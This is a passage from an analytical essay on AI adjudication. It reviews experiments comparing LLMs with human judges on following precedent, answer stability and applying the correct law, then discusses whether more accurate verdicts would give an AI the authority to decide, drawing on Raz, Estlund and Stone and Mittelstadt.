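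In an experiment on whether to uphold a conviction, GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the precedent, while the judges paid little attention to it and were more lenient when the defendant was remorseful. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40 per cent of the judges.

Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule without regard to sympathy, policy or the result. Legal realists hold that judges do not really decide this way, and many also think that judges sometimes should not.

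Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction again and gave policy reasons in favour of the existing precedent. The defendant's character made a measurable difference only when they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge.

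Posner and Saran then ran the experiment on newer models, in 14 combinations of model and settings. Twelve gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. But in four of the eight runs where a model could read the full documents, the result depended on which defendant was on trial, and in one of those four the remorseful man did worse. They suggest that GPT-4o had missed the cues about his character because it worked from summaries. This doesn't fit their description of the experiment very well, since the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

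These runs give reason to worry that some models may treat parties differently because of who they are. But the two defendants differed in both nationality and remorse, so the runs can't show what the models were reacting to. None of the eight models in the car accident case favoured the sympathetic party. A proper test for discrimination would change only a name or a nationality, and neither study did that.

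### Were the judges making mistakes?

Klerman and Spamann's design counts every departure from the stated law as an error. A legal realist would say that some of the judges departed from it deliberately and for good reason. Parker's injuries were gruesome, and it is hard to justify a cap that leaves her with a third of what a court thinks she lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down this one in 2019, so a judge who avoided it in the study in 2018 arguably anticipated the change. On this view, courts keep the law tolerable by bending rules that produce bad results, and an AI that never bends them would make the law worse.

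Posner and Saran think judges' aversion to caps could explain the pattern in the rulings, though they say the sample is too small to establish this. Judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law required it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was larger under South Dakota's standard, which gives judges more discretion, than under Wyoming's rule. Two Wyoming judges openly avoided the cap by invoking a public-policy exception.

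A formalist can reply that the Kansas court publicly gave constitutional reasons, which other judges and the legislature could read and dispute. When a judge reaches the same result through a strained reading of the precedents, the real reason goes unstated, so nobody can dispute it. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who chose Nebraska law when Kansas law was correct, none mentioned the cap.

Many of the departures also look like ordinary mistakes. In the South Dakota versions, 26 judges departed from the law as the experiment defined it, and 14 of them fell into the trap about where the parties lived. A dislike of caps may have made some judges check their reasoning less carefully, but it can't explain five of those 14 mistakes, which led to Kansas law and so reduced Parker's damages.

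Some of these judges may also have made a choice the law allowed. South Dakota's standard requires a court to consider several connections, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always requires the law of the parties' home state. Some of the materials in the file even allowed a court to ask which state had the better law. If Posner and Saran are right, this was one of Hart's borderline cases, and the experiment scored a permissible choice as an error. The fairest comparison would then be Wyoming alone, where GPT-5 still did better than the judges but by a smaller margin, following the rule in all 100 runs while they followed it in 10 of 13 cases.

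Posner and Saran don't conclude that the AI is the better judge. In the war-crimes study, they argue that GPT-4o ruled like the law students, so anyone who thinks it outdid the judges must also think students would make better judges. They would consider using AI for low-stakes disputes where the rules can be applied mechanically, the public agrees that they should be, and human judges can review the result. In the later study, they leave open whether greater formalism makes LLMs better or worse than human judges.

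The comparison with students is weaker than it is made to sound. Students would be worse than judges at running a trial, weighing a witness's evidence or noticing that a rule is about to cause trouble, but that doesn't make them worse at applying a precedent, which is the main thing law schools teach them to do. GPT-5's score of 100 per cent makes it the better judge only if formalism is the right way to judge. The experiments show fairly convincingly that the strongest models can apply rules more consistently than judges, at least when the file is complete. They can't settle how much formalism a community should want, or whether accuracy gives anyone a right to decide.

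Evidence from bail decisions can support both sides. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a conventional machine-learning model to predict that risk and estimated that following its predictions could cut jailing rates by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Part of the model's advantage came from judges also considering the seriousness of the crime and public safety. A formalist would conclude that the judges undermined the statute, and a realist that they protected the public by considering something important it left out.

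### Different answers to the same question

Applying rules reliably requires giving the same answer when the same question is asked again, and leading AI models don't always do this. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, with the facts and the best arguments for each side. They asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, putting each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Claude 3.5's answers still varied on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4 per cent. Answers from OpenAI's o1, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, varied on 14 of the 50 questions they tried with it.

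A question counted as unstable if just one answer in 20 differed from the rest, so the 43 per cent figure for GPT-4o can include questions it answered almost uniformly. Experienced judges had also disagreed on these questions. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently each time. That is little comfort to a losing party who would have won on another run. But litigants in human courts also depend on luck, since a different panel of judges might have decided the other way.

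All these models are now obsolete, and newer ones are very consistent on questions with a right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer all five times on more than 90 per cent of questions from the American law school admission test. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer each time, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers corrected very few errors. The test measures reasoning and reading, though, and its questions are very different from an appeal on which the judges disagree.

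The closest thing to a repeat with newer models and hard cases comes from Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four "advocate" models write arguments for both sides. They then asked 20 "judge" set-ups to decide, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so the merits of the cases should have cancelled out. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half as

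p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 0.25.

Every judge model was open to persuasion. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the steadier, at roughly 66 to 79 per cent. A judge should respond to good arguments, so the ideal figure isn't 50 per cent. Suttle and Lillis also found signs that some models looked hard to persuade only because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. There is no human comparison, though litigants who pay for expensive barristers evidently believe that human judges can be swayed too.

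Changing the question's wording can also change the answer. Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found models highly sensitive to phrasing, and *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon and colleagues, 2025) found that slight rewording often produced markedly different answers to legal questions. GPT-5's score in the car accident case held up when the instructions changed, which is reassuring but only one test. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that asking which party should win a case is a different task from asking a focused question about what a text means, so a model could be consistent on one and erratic on the other.

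A model's answer to the same question can also change over time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers on 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran those seven scenarios ten more times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model was still sold under the same name. The researchers' company, Aethis, sells a competing system that runs rules as code, so they have an interest in making LLMs look unreliable. Even so, silent changes are a problem for an adjudicator, because two applicants with identical facts could get opposite rulings a month apart without knowing why.

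### When nobody supplies the law

The file in the car accident case contained every legal source GPT-5 needed, and two memoranda explained what the dispute was about. Real adjudicators often have to work out for themselves which law applies.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether AI models choose the right version of the law, using Chinese civil cases from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the older law. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and compared the provisions they chose with those the courts had cited. A model got credit for a provision only if it also chose the right version. With reasoning switched on, all nine scored above 70 per cent on cases under the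 new law and below 25 per cent on cases under the old law.

When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which version of the law it came from, the models were right at least 88 per cent of the time. They also scored above 80 per cent on abstract questions about when each version applies. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 13 to about 50 per cent. So the models' errors came mostly from failing to apply a rule they had learned. Lawyers on both sides would normally point out which law applies, but someone contesting a fine without a lawyer might not know that there was an older law.

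Models also make up law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase doesn't show that models are getting worse, because more people are using AI for legal work, but the paper also reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. An AI adjudicator is much safer when it works from a fixed set of documents than when it has to recall precedents from memory.

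Writing a whole ruling is harder than choosing between two given answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested LLMs on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average, the models got 72 per cent of the facts right, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced judges found what they called "cardinal errors" in the written work. One warning was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is worrying for any system that relies on a busy person to review drafts. The test predates the current generation of models, which might perform very differently.

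### Rules nobody has written down

All these tests concern written law, but communities also enforce norms that nobody has stated. A newcomer learns them by noticing who is shunned. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out which norms a group enforces and act on them. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, treats norms in much the same way in her model of classification and boycott.

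Their experiment places a newcomer with two established agents. All three answer difficult exam questions and can revise their answers over three rounds after reading one another's reasoning. The established agents share a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." The researchers used 48 silly norms so that no model could have learned them in training. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the established agents were copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The newcomer benefited from being accepted, because it scored better on the exam questions when it could read the others' reasoning.

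In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to learn from. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, hardly helped it follow norms. The newcomer had instructions to find "constructive ways" to restart a discussion if others were avoiding it, but no indication that a norm might be the reason. So this was partly a test of whether an agent realises it is being punished.

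The researchers then added a second model, called a normative module, that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. The simplest kind reads transcripts of the established agents and rewrites the message to match their style. Another kind compares answered messages with ignored ones, writes down a guess at the rule and applies it. The modules helped a great deal. Messages edited by the simplest kind followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Across all the modules, Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models in the detailed results, averaged 69 per cent, against about 35 per cent for the two smaller ones. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was not.

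Wynn and colleagues next gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they were at following the norm, the more habits they copied. In one case the real norm was the lightning bolt, but the module's written guess also included a star symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were irrelevant.

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, because the newcomer gets its answers without having to find out which symbol mattered. A better test is whether the newcomer copies more selectively when copying has a downside, as young children do in similar experiments. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood the norm would have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Instead, both norm-following and accuracy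 fell steeply in nearly every set-up, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B.

An adjudicator with this weakness would be dangerous because it might mistake a common habit for a rule. If most sellers on a marketplace happen to sign their messages "kind regards", it might treat leaving the phrase out as misconduct. This is an extrapolation, because the agents in the experiment had to follow norms themselves, not judge anyone else's conduct.

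The models were also small. The newcomer had 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the largest module had 31 billion, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Larger models would probably follow the norms more often, because the 31-billion-parameter model did much better than the others. It is harder to guess whether they would also stop copying the habits, because copying increased along with norm-following in these experiments. A more direct test for an AI adjudicator would be to give a leading model the record of whom a group had shunned and whom it had tolerated, then ask it to rule on a case the group had not yet seen.

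## Would better verdicts give an AI the right to decide?

Suppose the doubts about reliability go away. An AI adjudicator now finds the right version of the law, ignores irrelevant facts about the parties and gives the same answer in April that it gave in March. In every test it makes fewer mistakes than human judges. Many people would conclude that it ought to decide cases, and some would add that it has the right to. The best argument for that right has two premises:

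1. Whoever helps people act best on the reasons that already apply to them has authority over them.
2. An AI adjudicator's rulings will do this better than human rulings.
3. So the AI adjudicator has authority over the people it judges.

"Authority" here means a right to settle the matter, not just being treated as having settled it. The argument that better verdicts would give an AI this right resembles an old one for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out, political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people with such knowledge should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats reply that the questions have no true answers, or that knowledge of them is evenly spread. Neither reply helps much against an AI that does judge better. If the argument fails, it is probably because knowing the right answers does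 not give anyone the right to rule.

### Authority as a service

The first premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says the theory addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Its main claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working things out for herself.

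A seller in the online marketplace has reasons to refuse buyers who harass people and to serve those who don't. Suppose she classifies 80 of 100 messages correctly, the AI system classifies 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 messages on average, and the system will be right about 18 of those. If she follows her own view whenever they disagree, she will get 80 right, but if she lets the system's ruling replace her view, she will get 90 right. Raz therefore holds that an authority's directive pre-empts a person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more reason to weigh.

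Adjudicators suit this theory well. Each party to a dispute has a stake in it, so both would usually do better by following an impartial stranger. Raz used an arbitrator as an example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). But the two people in his example had agreed to abide by the arbitrator's decision, and premise 1 doesn't include that condition.

Raz's *The Service Conception* pairs the normal justification thesis with an independence condition, which requires that the matter be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition explains why a matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom people marry. It protects people much less from the authority of adjudicators. The buyer can't insist on deciding for himself whether he harassed the seller, because she could insist on the same thing, so somebody else has to decide. The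 condition may still matter for whole communities. It might be better for a town to work out for itself how much rudeness its residents should put up with, even if it does so clumsily. Raz was writing about individuals, so this extends his view, but it would matter in borderline cases, where whoever decides also makes a little policy.

Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticizes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A buyer can't tell from one ruling whether the system outperforms the human moderators. He would need the results of random checks, published by somebody other than the vendor. Few operators publish such results, so an AI adjudicator could be better than the humans and still fail Raz's test because nobody affected could know that it was better.

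### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Premise 2 requires a way to tell whose rulings are better, and formalists and realists disagree about that. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed a test meant to avoid the disagreement. A program would compete with, say, ten average judges on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would assess the opinions without knowing which were the program's. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's did, the program would be good enough to be a judge. It wouldn't have to beat the best judges, because it would replace other judges too.

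Volokh also suggests how such a program could reach its decisions. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each opinion was, and choose the result with the highest score:

r* = argmax P(M(r)), for r in R

R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P measures how persuasive an opinion is. For the message about visiting the shop on Saturday, if the best opinion finding harassment would persuade seven of ten panel members and the best opinion clearing the buyer would persuade four, the program would find harassment. Volokh doesn't mind how the program produces the opinions. He would prefer one that generated millions of them and screened them against precedent over one that applied legal rules step by step, if the first persuaded the panel more often.

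He reasons that someone persuaded by an opinion believes its result is correct, so she can't sensibly add that its author is bad at judging. This is hard to deny, but she may be wrong to be persuaded. A panel like the judges in the car accident experiment might have marked GPT-5 down for following the law. The test would then reward agreement with the profession's habits. Persuasiveness also depends on skill. If a program wrote better arguments for landlords than for tenants, it would tend to decide for landlords, and its opinions would read well. Giving the panel the full case file and the best opposing opinion would reduce this problem.

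For questions of fact, Volokh proposes a better test that measures correctness directly. The contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers knew the truth, for example because conclusive evidence had turned up later.

He would have courts promote an AI assistant to judge the way a law firm promotes an associate to partner. The firm reviews the associate's drafts one by one until it trusts her enough to promote her, and courts could do the same with an AI assistant once judges almost never needed to change its drafts. But judges who approved drafts without much thought would make the assistant look more ready than it is, so the blind test is better evidence.

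Volokh thinks the United States would need constitutional authorisation for AI judges, because its constitution was written with human ones in mind. He doesn't claim that passing the test would itself make a program a judge, so the test is a guide to whom a community should appoint. A more recent defence of AI judging also depends on an appointment, though less openly. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a democratic republic founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored LLM called Judge.AI applies them and can give advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a law as written, must welcome this arrangement. That may be right, but the republic has already chosen Judge.AI, so nobody there needs to ask what gave it the right to decide.

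### Expertise and the boss

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing best is enough to give someone the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He said in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that this question can have a good answer, but he doesn't accept "because I know best" as one, even when it is true.

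The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a related objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), arguing that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. If I would do better by obeying you, I have a good reason to take your advice, but that doesn't obviously give you the standing to demand that I take it.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use the example of a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You invest well, care about her and would manage her money carefully, but none of this entitles you to take over her finances. Raz could reply that his independence condition rules this out, because people should run their own finances even if they run them badly. That reply is less useful in adjudication, where the condition rarely applies. If a company started issuing uninvited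 rulings on every dispute between neighbours in a city, and all its rulings were excellent, premise 1 would imply that the rulings bind the neighbours. I doubt many neighbours would agree, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making.

Political philosophers have made the same point about dictators. Scott Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Hershovitz objects that the thesis gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection stronger than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command.

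Even if better results were all that mattered, they might not support full deference. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that people would probably do better with a habit of obeying that they can break. Suppose the seller can recognise three of the system's ten mistakes as blunders, perhaps because it took an obvious joke literally. If she overrides it only in those cases, she gets 93 messages right instead of 90. Raz made some allowance for clear mistakes, so the gap between his view and the paper's may be small. The gap is wider for verdicts than for advice, though, because losing parties are quick to see blunders, and a verdict that each party may override on that ground settles very little.

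Accuracy still matters to Estlund. He points out that a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong. A jailer who thinks the jury erred still may not free the prisoner, and neighbours may not punish a man the jury acquitted. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to get things right. A coin toss would be fair in one sense, but if courts decided guilt that way, it is hard to see why the jailer should obey the verdict. So a court needs to be reasonably accurate, but it needn't be the most accurate decision-maker available.

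Legitimate authority also needs a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, which for Estlund excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. An AI adjudicator could fail this test even if premise 2 is true, because a legal realist can reasonably doubt that the AI that scores best at following rules is the best judge. Estlund compares this to religion. Even if one faith is true, it doesn't follow that its followers may rule over people who reasonably doubt it.

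Some philosophers think this gives too little weight to results. Suppose that among every 1,000 innocent defendants, human judges convict 40 and the AI convicts 20. If a state keeps the human judges because nobody has authorised the AI, 20 more innocent people go to prison, and it would be little comfort to them that the judge had been properly appointed. Anyone who takes Estlund's side should admit that this is a real harm. The natural response is to authorise the AI quickly rather than conclude that it never needed authorisation.

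The philosopher Jason Brennan has another reply, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He agrees that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power, and instead bases his case for epistocracy on an "anti-authority tenet", which is roughly the idea that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. A litigant could use this argument to say that a careless human judge has no right to decide her case. If she is right, the judge should be replaced, but her argument doesn't show who the replacement should be unless the AI is the only competent candidate.

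### Who decides, how and for what ends

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes what power is for, how its holders use it and who has the right to hold it, which people often confuse when they call a system legitimate. An AI tribunal for unpaid wages might have a good purpose, which is getting workers the money they earned. It might also use its power properly, which for Lazar would require staying within a limited field, following rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike, letting the parties see and answer the evidence, and being open to challenge. But a software company could set up such a tribunal without asking anyone, which would leave open whether the tribunal had the right to decide.

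Lazar thinks it matters who holds power because power over others is suspect even when people use it well. It exposes the people subject to it to wrongful interference, makes them unequal to those who hold it, and takes decisions about their shared life away from them. Good results can outweigh these objections but don't remove them.

Stone and Mittelstadt adopt the three questions but label them differently. They use "legitimacy" for who may hold power, which Lazar calls "authority", while Lazar uses "legitimacy" for how people exercise power. Using the example of a bail hearing, they ask why Magistrate Smith may decide it and Joe may not. Joe might be fairer, quicker and better informed, but these qualities describe how he would use the power and don't explain why he should have it. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that legitimacy is prior to fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency.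 They warn that people debating how to make an algorithm fair can take for granted that its owner should have the power.

The other qualities still matter, even though they aren't "prior". Stone and Mittelstadt accept that these qualities can limit a legitimate power. A magistrate who takes bribes, for example, exceeds her power. They also accept that a good purpose can make using illegitimate power permissible, all things considered. Apartheid South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right to let it enforce the law against murder.

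If competence can't settle who has the right to decide, something else has to. Stone and Mittelstadt examine consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as possible sources of that right, and expect different systems to need different ones.

### Consent

In private life, the right to decide usually comes from consent, which is why an arbitrator with no public office can decide a dispute. The consent must be informed and voluntary, and it is voluntary only if there is a reasonable alternative.

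The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator does fairly well by this standard, because the respondent can still refuse it after the dispute has begun. Two building firms with lawyers can make that choice freely. For this reason, Volokh recommends arbitration as a place to test AI judging. He suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and approve an AI arbitrator only if both found its answers acceptable.

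A clause in a standard-form contract is very different. Someone opening a bank account might accept 40 pages of terms, one of which sends all disputes to an AI arbitrator. She hasn't read it, couldn't negotiate it if she had, and may find the same clause at every other bank. Stone and Mittelstadt identify three ways people lose their choice over automated systems: there may be only one provider, every provider may use such a system, or the provider that doesn't may be too far away or otherwise impractical. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid.

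Defenders of AI arbitration clauses can point out that standard-form contracts already send consumers to human arbitrators, and American courts generally enforce those clauses. But if consumers never really agreed to human arbitration, the comparison counts against both kinds of clause. It does show that the problem lies more in the contract than in the use of AI.

Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that consent can be informed, because AI systems are opaque and many people will never understand how they work. They may be asking for too much, since nobody understands what happens in a human arbitrator's brain either. A party mainly needs to know who chose the system, what sort of cases shaped it, how often it errs and who can correct it. Vendors could publish all of that, though many treat it as proprietary.

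They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems that people can reasonably do without. For an AI adjudicator, valid consent would probably require each party to agree after the dispute arises, with a human alternative available at a similar price. Consent could never cover criminal trials. Defendants don't consent to being tried by human judges, so courts must get their right to decide from something other than consent.

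### Public reason

The philosopher John Rawls argued that, because reasonable people disagree about religion, morality and the good life, political power is legitimate only if its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. In his view, those who hold power must be able to justify these essentials with public reasons, which appeal to common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values such as equal basic rights. Reuben Binns has proposed using public reason to settle disagreements between people who deploy algorithms and people subject to the algorithms' decisions.

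An AI adjudicator would then have to judge people by standards that could be defended to all of them in these terms. It couldn't find a woman guilty of indecency based on one religion's view of modesty. This requirement excludes some bad standards but leaves many choices open, and Stone and Mittelstadt think the approach falls short there. Rawls meant public reasons for constitutional fundamentals, but automated systems raise much more detailed questions.

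Suppose the marketplace's system accurately rates 100 messages as 70 per cent likely to be harassment. If the threshold for a violation is below 70 per cent, the system will wrongly condemn about 30 buyers, and if it is above 70 per cent, the system will fail about 70 sellers. Which is worse depends on how much a suspension hurts and how frightening the messages are, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about predicting reoffending, where somebody has to weigh wrongful detention against crimes that detention would have prevented.

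They allow two exceptions. The first is for systems that have become so central to social institutions that they raise the fundamental questions Rawls had in mind. The second is for cases where the people affected may share enough beliefs to settle the details, as the members of a profession might. For example, an AI that settled disputes between diamond dealers could rely on the customs of the trade, but one that settled disputes between patients and hospitals would have no such common ground.

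Human judges face these questions too, and public reason doesn't determine exactly how much proof they should demand. But they can usually say that a legislature or a higher court set the standard.

### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democracy, because it can authorise power even when people still disagree. They object that power lets some people decide for others. Democracy weakens this objection by giving each citizen equal influence over who holds power and on what terms.

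A legislature could authorise AI adjudicators without voters having to approve a model's design or its rulings. Legislatures already authorise insurance companies, set their capital requirements and forbid discrimination without setting anybody's premium. For example, a legislature might let an AI decide parking appeals, fix the standard of proof, require independent audits, guarantee an appeal to a person and make the permission expire after three years.

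Stone and Mittelstadt accept that institutions with legitimate power, such as courts, don't need fresh approval each time they buy new tools. But they think a new relationship arises when an outside firm starts making choices that affect the outcome. Their example is Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a risk score that American judges have used in decisions about pretrial detention. The public had authorised the judges but not Northpointe. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that such systems operate within institutions that were already coercive.

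An experiment reported by the German legal scholar Christoph Engel in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the supplier does matter. It gave four LLMs three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. When this meant diverting a trolley with a lever, all four intervened more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing a man off a bridge or sacrificing a patient, Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three were quite willing. Trolley problems are very different from parking appeals, but a court that changes its supplier may unknowingly change its moral outlook.

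Engel also explains that German constitutional law requires a statute behind any interference with freedom or property. The official who uses the power must also have been appointed through a chain of decisions leading back to parliament. A statute could authorise AI adjudication, but the appointment requirement is harder to meet because nobody appoints a model as they appoint a judge. A minister might approve a particular version, but if the vendor silently updates it, the version deciding cases is no longer the one the minister approved. German law does allow private bodies to exercise public powers in exceptional cases, and superior expertise is one possible justification. Better verdicts could therefore help an AI adjudicator obtain authority from a legislature, but they wouldn't supply that authority themselves.

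Lazar adds that the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it properly, since otherwise they would be consenting to something they couldn't check. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar is pessimistic about whether the most powerful AI systems, which are deeply inscrutable, could pass this test.

Equal influence is also an ideal that no democracy achieves. Rich people and organised industries have more say than others, and AI companies would presumably lobby for a law that let courts buy their products. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that imperfect authorisation is better than none. This seems right, but it is hard to judge how much lobbying can influence a law before the law no longer authorises anything.

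### Keeping people coordinated

Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests a less demanding, functional standard, under which a classifier needs only the qualities that keep people using its classifications. It doesn't matter whether the classifier is a council, a king or an LLM. Consent and elections matter only if people would stop using the classifier without them.

In an experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants paid a 30 per cent tax that went to organisations on a list, and they could spend some of their earnings on a say in which ones received it. They paid more for a bigger say, and those with more influence were also more willing to pay the tax. But most correctly expected others to choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and colleagues conclude that participants wanted influence mainly to get the results they preferred. If people in general are like this,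 an AI adjudicator that produced popular results could keep them coordinated even if nobody had authorised it.

The functional view explains why a verdict can bind even experts, which is hard to explain from premise 1 alone. Raz accepted that authority could vary from person to person, so that an expert on medicines might not be bound by a government's rules about them. But a verdict that bound only people with poor judgement would be useless. On the functional view, even an expert has a reason to follow a ruling once everyone else follows it.

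But this makes authority too easy to acquire. When the marketplace's forecasts displaced its moderators, each seller had a good reason to follow them because the other sellers did. By the normal justification thesis, the system would then have gained authority by taking over, and a worse system would have gained it the same way had it arrived first. The functional view gives no grounds for objecting, since it isn't about who should have power. It doesn't cover the third buyer in the model, whom sellers may freely cheat. It also offers no way to choose between two systems that would both keep people coordinated but condemn different people.

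Raz considered the objection that he had overlooked a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and asked whether consent or identifying with one's community might create it. Human judges can at least claim to belong to the community they judge, while an AI system could get a place in that community only from the people who decided to use it.

### When the alternative is no ruling

For many people, a human judge isn't a realistic alternative. A tenant whose landlord keeps her $600 deposit would pay a lawyer more than that to get it back, so she gives up and the landlord's decision stands. Volokh expects AI judges to make courts cheaper, faster and more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* calls AI "likely irresistible" for overburdened courts.

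This is the most persuasive practical argument for AI adjudication, partly because it relies so little on premise 2. Even if a human judge would be right in 90 cases out of 100 and the AI in 85, the AI is far better for the tenant than nothing.

The tenant needs a ruling that binds her landlord, though, and he hasn't agreed to anything. She could get a free advisory opinion without anyone's authorisation, and it might help her negotiate, but he could ignore it. A ruling might still bind him under what Estlund calls normative consent, the idea that refusing to accept an authority has no effect when the refusal is itself wrong. If you have helped me a great deal and now need me to help clean your garage under your direction, I can't escape the duty by wrongly refusing. Estlund uses this idea to explain why juries bind people who never agreed to them. It also seems to apply to a landlord who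 rejects the only affordable tribunal because he wants to keep the deposit. But if the state could reasonably supply a human judge, it doesn't apply to a landlord who says he would accept one.

So the argument depends heavily on why there is no ruling. Lazar holds that a good end can justify objectionable power only when nothing less objectionable would achieve a comparable result. A country with a ten-year backlog and too few trained judges may have no better option than an AI tribunal. In a rich country that has cut its courts' budget, the government created the shortage and could end it. An AI tribunal would make the government less likely to do so, since the treasury could point to the tribunal whenever someone asked for more judges.

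The argument is also hard to reconcile with consent. Wealthier litigants could still choose whether to use an AI tribunal. The people who would gain most from one can't afford anything else, and by Stone and Mittelstadt's standard their agreement to use it is the least voluntary.

AI rulings might not be cheap for the people who need them, either. The American Arbitration Association's fee for AI-led arbitration is about four times the tenant's deposit. If the price fell to $10, she could bring her claim, but a debt collector could also bring 50,000 claims against people who wouldn't know how to respond. A legislature could deal with some of this by limiting bulk filing and offering either side a human hearing at the same price, but if many people chose one, the courts would still need more judges.

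## Can an AI give the reasons that a verdict requires?

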